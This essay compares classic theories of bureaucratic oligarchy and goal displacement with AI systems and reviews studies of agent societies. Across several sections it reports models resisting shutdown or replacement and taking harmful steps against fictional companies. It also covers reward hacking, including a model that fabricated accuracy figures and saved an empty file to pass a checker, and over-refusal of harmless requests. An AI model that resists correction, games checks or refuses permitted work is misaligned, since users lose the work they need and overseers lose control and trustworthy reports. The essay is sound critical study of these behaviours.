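Some of these effects depend on the body, such as any that work through testosterone, which an AI system does not have. If power changes behaviour mainly through mood, a system without moods would not change in that way.

Michels's explanation of attachment to office also depends on the official's personal history. A deputy compares his life with the factory work he left, and thinks the party owes him something for his years of service. A language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, usually changes little during use, because its parameters stay fixed unless the developer retrains it. After handling ten thousand grievances, it is the same model it was before the first, although it may have kept notes. Those notes could preserve a habit, such as settling small claims without asking the members. The members might then find the system as set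 in its ways as a long-serving secretary, even though it felt no pride in its post.

Incentives are easier to reproduce without a person. A simple program that picks the division with the highest payment to itself would take the 150 points every time, without being changed by holding power. For an AI system to behave this way, something in its goals or training must lead it to favor higher payments to itself. A language model has no use for points in a laboratory game, so if it takes more than its share, it may be doing so only because the game seems to call for it.

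### A legislature of AI agents

In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) built a society of 17 language-model agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Over ten sessions, the agents debated and passed laws while the researchers introduced a budget crisis and a water shortage. Under the loosest rules, debate turned into threats. One legislator told the others, "Pass this bill, or I'll gut your districts' projects one by one."

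The researchers wrote the corruption into the agents, so this result is not evidence that power corrupts AI systems. Each agent's instructions described a traumatic past, deep fears, a hidden agenda and the conditions under which it would abandon its principles. One of the core beliefs was "Power is the only currency that matters". Srinivasan and Patapati do not report comparing these agents with agents that lacked such personalities, or comparing the same agent before and after it took office. The simulation shows that a language model can play an ambitious politician when its instructions describe one. The researchers fairly call it a mirror of how language models perceive humanity.

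Srinivasan and Patapati also tested whether rules could restrain such characters. Their "Power-Preservation Index" fell from 1.85 under the loosest rules to 0.92 when they added a charter of principles to the legislators' and prime minister's instructions, and to 0.45 when an AI mediator also guided the debate. But a program calculates this index by searching speeches, bills and media reports for certain kinds of language, such as proposals to suspend civil liberties. The charter required agents to put public welfare first and include minorities, and an agent that adopted this language would lower the score even if it voted as before. The number of laws passed rose from two to nine, which is better evidence that the agents acted differently, although a legislature can pass many laws in its own interest. They acknowledge that the index can miss subtle manipulation and that they ran each version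 only a few times.

A better test would borrow Bendahan and colleagues' design. It would give the same model office in some runs and an ordinary role in others, leave its personality out of the instructions, and measure what it decides rather than what it says. The decisions should affect something that matters for its work, such as how much computing time it receives or whether the members' auditor can read its records. If the model favoured itself only when it held office, that would be evidence that office had an effect, but it would not explain why.

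### Imitating ambitious people

One possible reason is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, including politicians' memoirs and novels about court intrigue, so a model playing a party secretary may act as secretaries do in that writing. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that we can understand such systems as playing characters, and that the play can still do harm. For example, a model playing a jealous secretary could delete a rival's file whether or not it felt any jealousy.

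People also write about dutiful clerks and secretaries who retire gladly, which weakens this argument. Developers train their models further to behave as helpful assistants, so a model's usual character is probably closer to the clerk. If so, holding office would not be enough to make it act like the ambitious secretary. *Democracy-in-Silico* does not answer this objection, because its design specified the ambition. Imitation could well explain occasional lapses, but it gives little reason to expect a steady drift towards oligarchy unless the instructions or circumstances keep suggesting the ambitious character.

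### Training and selection in place of a career

A career gives an official a reason to please whoever can promote him. Training can produce similar habits in an AI system, because the developer repeatedly adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is more like breeding than paying a salary, since the system need not receive or want anything once it is in use. A sheepdog herds because people bred from dogs that herded, and it would herd even if it were never rewarded. Similarly, if human raters preferred answers that made the system seem hard to replace, training would make such answers more common.

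Selection can also act on whole models. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. People wanted to keep the model because of how it talked, and that was enough to bring it back without the model having any goal of staying in service. If developers learn from such episodes which qualities keep customers, later models may have more of those qualities.

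Training still differs from a career in its time span. An official's actions today affect his position years later, whereas training scores tasks that are short compared with a term of office. A system's score for drafting a good wage claim does not depend on whether the union's members can still dismiss the system next year. Developers also choose among a small number of models and can reject one that tries to entrench itself, if they notice. Training is therefore a plausible substitute for an official's wish to please, because scores can reward pleasing behaviour directly, but a weaker substitute for his long-term defence of his post. This argument will be weaker if developers train systems on much longer tasks.

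### Staying in position as a means

An AI system might also try to keep its position because the position helps it achieve another goal. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A union secretary who cares only about the members' wages has a reason to stay in office, even if he is neither vain nor afraid of going back to the factory, because he can't raise wages after he leaves.

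*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that, in certain mathematical models of decision-making, the best course of action tends to be one that keeps more options open. Suppose a system can bring about any one of four wage settlements if it stays in its post, while a fifth settlement will follow if it leaves. If we know nothing about its preferences and treat all five as equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay in four cases out of five. With 99 settlements available in office and one outside, it will prefer to stay in 99 cases out of 100.

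Critics doubt that this tells us much about actual systems, because developers don't choose a system's preferences at random. Much of training is meant to make some preferences far more likely than others. Even random preferences may support less than Bostrom claimed. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to keep its later choices open and protect those desires from change. He did not find that such an agent would generally tend to preserve itself or acquire resources.

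A more serious objection, I think one that applies to human officials as well, is that someone else can often achieve the same goal.

A secretary who cares only about members' wages should be glad to make way for a better negotiator. He has a reason to resist only if he expects his successor to do worse or to want something different. But members are most likely to dismiss a secretary when they disagree with him, and then they will look for a successor who wants something different. He therefore has the strongest reason to resist when the members' right to dismiss him matters most.

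Whether an AI system has a reason to resist dismissal depends on its goal. If it aims to raise wages, dismissal would get in the way. A system that aims to carry out whatever the members decide would also carry out a vote to dismiss it, and one that only completes its current task has little to gain from keeping its position next year. This argument assumes fewer human traits than those based on imitation or a substitute career, but it requires a system that pursues a goal beyond its current task and puts that goal ahead of its instructions.

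### Tests of whether models resist replacement

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. Some models took harmful steps against the company or its staff when they faced replacement or when their assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task, in some cases despite an instruction to allow the shutdown.

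People who accept these observations disagree about what they show. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, re-examined an early version of the shutdown test. They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and had prioritized the task. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues later reported that some models resisted even under clearer instructions, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

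*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) makes a broader criticism. It compares research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and were quick to see human traits in animals. The experiments set in fictional companies are open to this criticism, because a model may recognise a familiar kind of story and continue it. However, Anthropic found that one of its models misbehaved much more often when it wrote that it believed the situation was real. This counts against the view that the models were only playing a role for observers, though a model's statements about its beliefs are uncertain evidence too.

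Why a system blocks its own dismissal matters less to a union's members than to psychologists. If it does so to finish a wage claim, the members have still failed to remove it. The reason does affect the remedy, since clearer instructions can resolve a conflict between two orders but may do little about a goal instilled in training.

### Talking like an official and acting like one

A model's statements about power are weak evidence of how it will behave. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that further training on human preferences made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down. But such answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models' answers to political questions changed when they could reply freely instead of choosing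 from a list, and when the request was reworded. People are inconsistent too, and in the second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, more than half of the ordinary leaders took money in a way they had not thought responsible.

Before attributing something like ambition to a model, we would want to see it protect its position across many kinds of work and under differently worded instructions, including ones that mention neither power nor survival. It should also do so when this makes its work worse, since otherwise it may only be trying to finish the task. The shutdown test results fall short of this. Schlatter and colleagues found that resistance varied with how clearly they told the models to allow the shutdown and how strongly the wording suggested self-preservation.

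An AI's conduct can still be a problem even if it depends on the wording of its instructions. An AI running a union's office would work under much the same instructions every day. If those instructions happened to bring out a domineering character, the members would have to deal with it daily, even if a researcher could remove it by changing a sentence. The members could change the sentence too, if they noticed the problem and knew which sentence to change.

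## Goal displacement in offices and in trained systems

An official who wants no power can still fail the people he works for by following their rules too closely. Merton explains in his 1940 essay on goal displacement, "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", how discipline that usually serves an office well can cause this failure.

### From reliability to red tape

Merton divides the process into four steps:

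1. An effective bureaucracy demands reliable responses and strict devotion to its regulations.
2. This devotion turns the rules into absolutes, and officials no longer connect them with a purpose.
3. Officials then find it hard to adapt to special conditions that the authors of the rules did not clearly foresee.
4. The qualities that make the bureaucracy efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular cases.

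The case of Bernt Balchen, the polar pilot whose Antarctic voyage broke the five years of residence he needed for citizenship, fits this sequence. A naturalisation bureau needs a residence rule because officials who judged each applicant's ties to the country would treat similar people differently. On Merton's reading, the officials then came to value literal compliance for its own sake. Lawmakers had presumably never imagined an applicant like Balchen, so a requirement that gave sensible results for most immigrants failed in his case.

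Merton's evidence for the change in the officials' attitude is thin. He took the case from a newspaper report quoted in a book, and the report gives the officials' reason but doesn't describe what they felt. The bureau said it could not treat the expedition's base, Little America, as American soil without trespassing on international questions, although Americans had explored and claimed the region. Officials who understood the purpose of the residence rule might have given the same answer, because settling territorial claims is not a naturalisation bureau's job.

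Following a rule even where it does not fit may also be the best policy overall. Suppose a residence rule gives the right answer for 990 of 1,000 applicants. Officials with discretion might correct eight of the ten mistakes but wrongly decide 30 of the other 990 cases through favouritism or poor judgement, making 32 mistakes instead of ten. So a bad result in one case does not by itself establish goal displacement. Goal displacement also requires that officials be ready to apply the rule even when they have the authority to make an exception and can see that the exception would serve the rule's purpose.

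### Burke's chickens

Merton also uses the idea of trained incapacity, in which training that once served someone well becomes a handicap under new conditions. Wais's *Trained Incapacity* traces the phrase to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who used it in 1914 for business people who had learned to see only the financial side of industry. The critic Kenneth Burke illustrated it with chickens that have correctly learned that a bell means food. When someone later rings the same bell to call them for punishment or, in Merton's version, to cut off their heads, they still come running.

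According to Wais, Burke pointed out that we can explain the chickens' behaviour without supposing that they are refusing to face reality or trying to escape it. They have to want food, but they don't have to be attached to the bell. In general, trained incapacity requires only a learner, a signal that accompanied success during training, and a later change that the learner does not recognise.

The chickens still want food and are mistaken about where the bell leads, which is different from valuing a rule for its own sake. If they could learn what was waiting for them, they would presumably stay away, whereas an official who valued the residence rule in itself would apply it even after someone explained the consequences. Merton treats the two cases together, but only the official who values the rule in itself has changed his goal.

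### The part that sentiments play

Merton says that these failures "clearly derive from structural sources", yet his explanation depends on feelings. He argues that discipline works only if strong sentiments support it, such as devotion to duty and a keen sense of the limits of one's authority. Organisations instil more of this devotion than they strictly need, much as an engineer makes a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. The devotion then shifts from the organisation's aims to the details of its rules. Calhoun (2010), in *On Merton's Legacy and Contemporary Sociology*, notes that Merton belonged to a Harvard reading group on the Italian theorist Vilfredo Pareto, whose idea of "motivating sentiments" had a lasting influence on him. By "structural", Merton means that the office produces the sentiments, whereas a structural mechanism in the stricter sense would work without them.

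Merton's supporting causes depend on feeling to different degrees. Graded careers, with promotion by seniority and a pension at the end, reward conformity and make officials timid. This is a leader-side motive, although training an AI system can also reward conformity. Pride of craft depends entirely on feeling. Merton thinks it may explain resistance to new routines better than self-interest does, and he observes that pickpockets delight in mastering the left front trouser pocket despite the risk. Without that pride, officials might still resist a new routine that threatened their jobs, but they would have no reason to defend the old one merely because they were good at it.

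Esprit de corps, the solidarity of officials who share a common fate and seldom compete, also depends on sentiment, but some of its effects could occur without sentiment. Merton cites reports that British officials punished elected superiors who slighted them. They withheld details from one who failed to recognise their status, and brought a domineering one more documents than he could sign, let alone read. Resentment explains why officials would do this on purpose, but an office of AI systems could overwhelm a union's committee without resentment, just by producing drafts faster than people can read them.

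Impersonal categorising depends least on feeling. General rules apply to classes of cases, so an official has to decide which class a case belongs to and can ignore everything else about it. Merton quotes an investigator's account of unemployed men at the Greenwich Employment Exchange in London, some of whom complained that the clerks had a superior attitude. But a note to the essay gives the investigator's own impression that the clerks were rushed and showed little sign of harshness or superiority. The complaint is therefore weak evidence of how the clerks felt. Printed forms often give the same offence, and so could any system that sorts thousands of claims by a few criteria.

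In Merton's four steps, sentiments are needed only to turn a rule that serves a purpose into an absolute. The demand for reliability would remain without them, because it comes from the people the office serves. Union members want two people with the same grievance to receive the same treatment, whether a clerk or an AI system handles it. The failure in special cases would also remain, because it results from applying a rule rigidly, whatever causes the rigidity.

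Conventional software does not need this step. A program that adds up days of residence and rejects any gap would have turned Balchen away on its first day of use, because nothing in it represents the purpose of the rule. Language models are harder to judge because they learn from examples and can often take account of circumstances that no rule mentions. They would put a rule above its purpose only if something in their training had the same effect as an official's devotion.

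### When the organisation becomes the purpose

Michels described a form of goal displacement in which preserving the organisation becomes the aim. He reported that the socialists of his day, including the most radical, argued that organisation was the only means of achieving socialism and so contained the party's "revolutionary content". They saw democracy as one form that organisation could take, and thought it better to give up democracy if the two came into conflict.

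Even a sincere socialist with no love of the party would have a reason to protect it at the members' expense if nothing else could bring about socialism. This becomes goal displacement when people keep protecting the party without asking whether it still leads to socialism. That question is unwelcome to people who depend on the party for their living or feel loyal to it.

Preserving an organisation, following rules and pursuing a measure for their own sake are separate failures. A union secretary whose committee judges him by the number of settlements he signs may sign poor ones to raise the number, and may break rules to do it. Another official may follow every rule while the union collapses. Preserving the organisation is the failure most closely connected with oligarchy, because people who regard the organisation as the purpose will resist its removal. An office that is too strict about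 rules or pursues the wrong measure serves members badly, but they may still be able to replace it.

The nearest match to Michels's case in trained systems comes from experiments in which models interfered with their own shutdown, but it is not a close one. Those experiments concern single systems with a task to finish, whereas Michels described a large group of people protecting an institution they shared. A supplier's staff might also keep an AI office running after it had stopped being useful, but their motive would be human.

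### Refusing harmless requests

The closest parallel in language models to treating a rule as an end in itself is needless refusal. Models trained to decline harmful requests also decline some harmless ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces such refusals to the wording left in harmful training examples after the explicitly harmful words are removed. Suppose many training examples ask for a friendly letter to a pensioner and then describe a fraud. A model might associate the harmless part of the request with refusal, and then decline to help a union write to its retired members. The study found that the harmless requests a model refused were closer to this leftover wording, in the model's internal representations, than those it accepted.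 This fits the explanation but does not prove that the wording caused the refusals.

If the explanation is right, these refusals resemble Burke's chickens more than Merton's officials. The officials applied a residence rule that, as written, did exclude Balchen. But no sensible safety rule forbids stopping a computer program, so a model that refuses to explain how has misread the case.

Training can also produce excessive caution through incentives more like those of a career. Suppose it penalises a harmful answer 20 times as heavily as a needless refusal, and let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful. Refusing has the lower expected penalty when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A model that learned this perfectly would refuse a request that was 90 per cent likely to be harmless, so it would have Merton's margin of safety without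 any sense of duty. This would be a reasonable policy if harmful answers were 20 times as bad as needless refusals. If the developer chose the figure mainly to avoid embarrassment, the members of a union using the model would face needless refusals because of a margin they did not want.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both kinds of mistake in 21 models with publicly available parameters. They used four collections of prompts and had other language models classify the replies. The table gives results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a collection that includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

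| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 per cent | 11.70 per cent |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 per cent | 0.30 per cent |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47 per cent | 0.00 per cent |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 per cent | 0.16 per cent |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 per cent | 29.71 per cent |

If the same strictness caused both the successes and the failures, as in Merton's last step, models that refused more harmless requests should have given fewer unsafe answers. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two was practically zero (−0.032). Airavata-7B did badly on both measures. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, so a model can be reliable without refusing many harmless requests.

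This does not refute Merton, because the models came from different developers and differed in much more than strictness. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes how a single model may refuse more requests that merely look harmful when developers strengthen its training against harmful ones. Better training could still reduce both mistaken refusals and compliance with harmful requests. Many of the models Al Hasan and Biswas tested are also small and older, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to the latest systems.

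One of their examples is close to Balchen's case. A user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declined to respond because its answer might seem discriminatory. A safeguard against prejudice thus denied a reply to someone it was presumably meant to protect. Al Hasan and Biswas think the mention of a group can be enough to trigger a refusal. This would again be a misreading of the case, though to the user it would look much like an official's devotion to the rules.

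### Passing the test without doing the work

In reward hacking, a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and processing data. The models could run commands and read and write files. Their instructions were to complete the task, and did not promise a reward or mention monitoring. Each task had an honest solution and a possible shortcut.

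One task required a five-stage program to prepare data, train a predictive model and report its accuracy. An automatic checker confirmed only that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, invented plausible numbers and saved an empty file. Its submission passed, and only a separate recalculation exposed the fabrication. A union secretary whose committee checks only that a report exists would be doing something similar if he reported a negotiation that never took place.

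The models took shortcuts in 0 to 13.9 per cent of runs. The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3, at 0.6 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 13.9 per cent, which share an architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which uses scores. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages models to pursue scores, but Thaman notes that the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Each model attempted only 40 separate jobs and 35 chains of linked jobs, so small differences between the other models mean little.

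A system trained this way may keep trying to satisfy the checker out of habit when nobody is scoring it. Gui (2026) looked for this habit in *Coding or Cheating?* by giving nine models 20 difficult programming problems from large public projects, three times each. Developers had solved these problems years before, so Gui removed their solutions from the project files and blocked internet access so that the models could not look them up.

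Nearly every model looked for an existing answer anyway. They searched the project's history for the later correction, and some then searched the rest of the computer. They usually tried to solve the problem themselves first and looked for the answer when they got stuck. No model searched for the answer on two of the easier problems. In one run, a model tried to download the correction, failed, and then worked out a solution from the code.

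Gui calls the behaviour a "learned shortcut", acquired in training environments where developers had left the answers within reach. This is plausible and would explain why the searches continued when there was nothing to find, but Gui did not observe the models' training. The searches might also reflect good engineering, since a programmer who needs to repair a widely used program should check whether somebody has already repaired it. Finding an existing fix helps a user who wants a working program, and it is a problem only if the user wants to know whether the model can solve the problem alone. The engineering explanation is less convincing for some models, which had identified the task as probably a test.

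The behaviour is not inevitable. Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempts on 19 of the 20 problems, and on the other it only inspected installed software, which Gui accepts as part of that job. The other models took more shortcuts on harder problems, which suggests that their goal displacement was incomplete. A system that pursued only the score would take a shortcut whenever it was easier than the work, but most of these models turned to shortcuts after the work had stalled. Thaman similarly found that models that took almost no shortcuts on standard jobs took more on harder versions.

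### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the measure. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the measure is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave early demonstrations in simple video games. It defined goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting and acts purposefully, but appears to pursue something other than the intended goal.

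In the game CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The program was rewarded only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the character generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. Like the bell in Burke's example, that end had always signalled a reward until someone changed the arrangement. Running there had earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so training gave the program no reason to distinguish the two.

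Another of their games comes closer to Merton's description of goal displacement, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". The player collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the program routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It did so because collecting keys had always been worthwhile in training, and no sentiment was involved.

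The remedy in CoinRun was more varied training. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to find coins everywhere. But small variations do not always work. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the program kept using the cheese's usual corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that corrected the goal without further information about rewards, though the program continued to learn in the changed levels. These experiments used small programs playing games, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is in language models.

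### Whether the system ever had the purpose

Merton's official once knew what the rule was for and then lost sight of it. Strictly speaking, the CoinRun program underwent no such displacement, because reaching the coin was only ever its designers' goal, and the program learned to head for the right-hand end instead.

The contrast is less sharp for actual officials. A clerk who joins the naturalisation bureau long after the law was passed, and learns only the manual, may never have known why residence matters. He would have handled Balchen's application the same way as a colleague who had forgotten. Language models also weaken the contrast, because they have learned from a great deal of writing about laws and their purposes. Many could explain why a country requires five years' residence, but it is uncertain whether that knowledge guides what they do.

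This affects the remedy. One can remind a forgetful official of the purpose and give him authority to make exceptions, or let applicants appeal to somebody who has that authority. A reminder would be useless to the CoinRun program, which needed training on levels where the coin was not always at the end. For language models, a reminder is at least worth trying. Gui reports that in earlier audits of programming tasks, naming the forbidden sources in the instructions reduced shortcuts, while cutting off the internet did not eliminate them. So the models could act on the purpose to some extent once somebody had stated it.

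Designers can also remove the shortcut without changing the system's goals. Thaman did this with measures such as putting the checker's private files out of reach, and shortcuts fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 per cent, with no loss of successful work. This is like locking the petty-cash box, which works whether the clerk is forgetful or dishonest. This approach requires somebody to find the weak points first, and it would not have helped Balchen, because the officials in his case were not taking a shortcut.

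More varied training faces a version of the problem in Merton's third step, because developers of an AI system will not foresee every unusual case, just as the people who wrote the residence rule did not foresee an Antarctic pilot. The CoinRun results are mildly encouraging, because the program learned to find coins in places where it had never seen one. Developers may therefore need only enough variety to separate the purpose from its usual signs, although it is much harder to judge how much is enough for a union's grievances than for the position of a coin.

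If a human secretary misunderstood the purpose of a rule, union members could explain it to him at the next meeting. If the AI system running their office had learned the wrong purpose and instructions failed to correct it, they would usually have to ask the supplier to retrain it.

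## Studies of groups of AI agents

In an office of AI agents working together, a few might come to dominate the rest. Researchers can test whether this happens without ambition by setting up groups of agents that have no careers and start out identical.

### Unequal work among identical agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) gave groups of 8 to 512 AI agents problems in planning, coding, reasoning and question answering. The agents all used the same language model, tools and basic instructions, and differed mainly in their place in the group. Some groups formed a chain, others a star around one central agent, and in others every agent could communicate with every other. The researchers recorded over 1.5 million interactions in about 98,000 runs.

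They describe the agents' work as a series of claims, such as proposed solutions and objections. An agent can revise a claim, contradict it, delegate part of the problem, or merge several claims into one. In their explanation of inequality, claims that have already attracted work tend to attract more. If x_i is the amount of work that claim i has attracted so far, the probability that the next piece of work goes to it is

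P(i) = x_i^β / (x_1^β + x_2^β + … + x_n^β),

where n is the number of claims and β is the strength of the tendency. Network researchers call this pattern preferential attachment. Suppose an AI office has three drafts of a wage claim, of which draft A has attracted eight comments and drafts B and C one each.

| β | Chance that the next comment goes to A | Chance for B and for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 per cent | 33 per cent each |
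| 0.16 | 41 per cent | 29 per cent each |
| 1 | 80 per cent | 10 per cent each |

Venkatesh and Cui estimated β at about 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model they used for most of the work. A claim with eight times as much earlier work as another was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to attract the next piece of work. This effect is weak for any single choice but can build up over many.

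Agents whose claims attracted work early tended to stay busy. In the larger groups, the busiest tenth of active agents did up to 34 per cent of the work. The paper also gives a lower set of figures, in which the busiest tenth's share rises from 17 per cent in groups of 8 to 29 per cent in groups of 512. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both sets of figures show that work was more concentrated in larger groups.

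Some of this inequality would occur by chance. If 1,000 pieces of work were assigned at random to 100 agents, the busiest ten would do about 16 per cent of it. Chance does not easily explain why work was more concentrated in larger groups, because the researchers also gave those groups more work. Concentration also depended on how the agents were connected. With GPT-4o-mini, the busiest tenth did 17 per cent of the work in chains and 32 per cent in stars, where one agent had a central position from the start. The figure was also 32 per cent where every agent could reach every other, so this level of concentration did not require a privileged position.

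It is less clear that agents chose claims because those claims had already attracted a lot of work. A good proposal would attract more work than a bad one even if nobody could see how much attention it had already received. The instructions also told agents to build on useful earlier reasoning rather than repeat it, so the tendency may partly reflect agents following instructions. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing agents false counts of earlier work and seeing whether their choices changed.

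An agent can also do a large share of the work without having authority over the group, just as a clerk can type most of a union's letters without influencing their content. Showing that the busiest agents were oligarchs would require evidence that the group adopted their proposals even when most of the other agents objected. The busiest agents also had no lasting position, because they kept no memory between runs and each run had only 20 steps.

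The study is a preprint, and the researchers tested only older models, all from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. With the smallest model, β was 0.07 and the busiest tenth of agents did 14 per cent of the work, compared with 25 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, which solved the most problems. Concentration might therefore increase further with more capable models, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

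### More argument than agreement

Larger groups produced claims well but combined them poorly. Venkatesh and Cui measured the ratio of merges to steps that expanded the work. It fell from 0.21 (about one merge for every five expanding steps) in short sequences of work in small groups to 0.07 (about one for every fourteen) in the longest 1 per cent of sequences in groups of 512. Because group size and sequence length both changed, the comparison does not show how much group size mattered.

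Sixty-eight per cent of the runs with the most intense activity failed. Hard problems might cause both the activity and the failure, so the researchers tested a remedy. Whenever the number of unmerged claims exceeded a set limit, the system made the agents combine them before continuing. The success rate rose by a relative 2 to 12 per cent, depending on the task and layout, and the busiest agents' share of the work fell. This is better evidence that a lack of merging does harm. It also shows that a procedural rule can make work less concentrated among agents without changing their goals.

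### Choosing well-connected partners

In *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) tested preferential attachment more directly. They told a language model that it was joining a social network, showed it 10 or 50 existing members with the number of connections each had, and asked it to choose two, three or five of them. They repeated this until the network had 1,500 members. Over more than a million decisions, models from four developers consistently favoured members who already had many connections.

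In the simplest version of the test, the models knew only how many connections each member had, so they had little else to base their choices on. The wording also invited them to act like people joining a social network, who often seek out popular members. The result shows that a group of AI agents can produce popular members without any agent seeking popularity. It is weaker evidence of what agents would do if they could judge one another's work.

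In other versions, the researchers also told the model one trait of each member, such as gender, age, religious practice or political orientation. The models favoured members who shared the newcomer's trait, a tendency called homophily. Politics and religion divided the networks most sharply. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* reports a similar pattern on a social network of chatbots, which engaged more with chatbots like themselves without being told to. However, each chatbot had instructions to play a character, and people like that character might well have behaved the same way.

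*Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* reports both patterns. Its agents discussed political issues and chose their own contacts. They formed clusters of similar opinion, and a few agents became very popular. Homophily could thus split AI agents into rival camps as easily as it could help them form a united group.

### Conventions and stubborn minorities

A popular agent gets attention but does not necessarily change what others do. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied how copies of one model come to behave alike. In most of the experiments, 24 agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and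 was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

The groups nonetheless settled on a single letter without a leader. With three of the four models, they did so by the time each agent had taken part in about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. These results differ from the simulations in which larger groups needed leaders to agree quickly, but choosing a letter is much easier than choosing a wage policy, and the agents had no reason to prefer one letter over another.

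The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have at first. Given a choice between Q and M, an agent with no memory chose each about equally often. But after meetings in which the two letters had done equally well, agents based on Llama 3.1 leaned towards M, and groups usually settled on it. A union that tested its AI systems one at a time could therefore miss a bias that appeared only when they worked together.

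Ashery and colleagues then added stubborn agents that always chose the losing letter. The share of agents needed to overturn the convention could be as low as 2 per cent with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, and as high as 67 per cent with Llama 2. This share depended heavily on which letter the stubborn agents promoted. A few could easily move a group towards a letter it already favoured, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any stubborn agents.

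This supports part of Mosca's argument that an organised minority can defeat a larger group, since the stubborn agents won by being consistent and had no vanity or ambition. But the researchers programmed them to be consistent, so the experiment does not show that such minorities form by themselves. The winners also gained no lasting power, because they would have had to start again if the group had moved on to a different choice.

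Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents developed conventions. The experiment is a version of a well-known game, so the models may have read about it in training and reproduced the known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that memory alone does not explain the result, because the winning letter varied and agents had to adapt to what their partners had just done. The reply is fairly convincing about the choice of letter, but it is harder to rule out that the models recognised the kind of game and knew that players should copy a successful choice. If so, agents might be slower to agree in an office, where the task would look less familiar.

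### Moltbook

These experiments were short and gave the agents very little to do. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has operated for longer and on a far larger scale. Agents post messages there, comment on them and upvote them. People create the agents and can give them instructions.

Attention on the site is very unequal. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined the site's first 12 days using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one member has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for the votes those posts received. By comparison, the coefficient for effort in Venkatesh and Cui's largest groups was 0.39. Accounts that arrived early gained a disproportionate share of the attention. According to the study, the site encourages this by showing vote counts and lists of popular posts.

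Other studies also found that a minority receives most of the attention, although they measured it differently. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all interactions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that ten communities contained 85 per cent of the posts. *MoltGraph* (2026) followed 11,874 agents for 30 days and found that the top 1 per cent accounted for 29 per cent of engagement. The same group had about 46 per cent of the total betweenness centrality, a measure of how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. An agent in such a position could affect what others learn by choosing what to pass on, as the editor of a party newspaper could.

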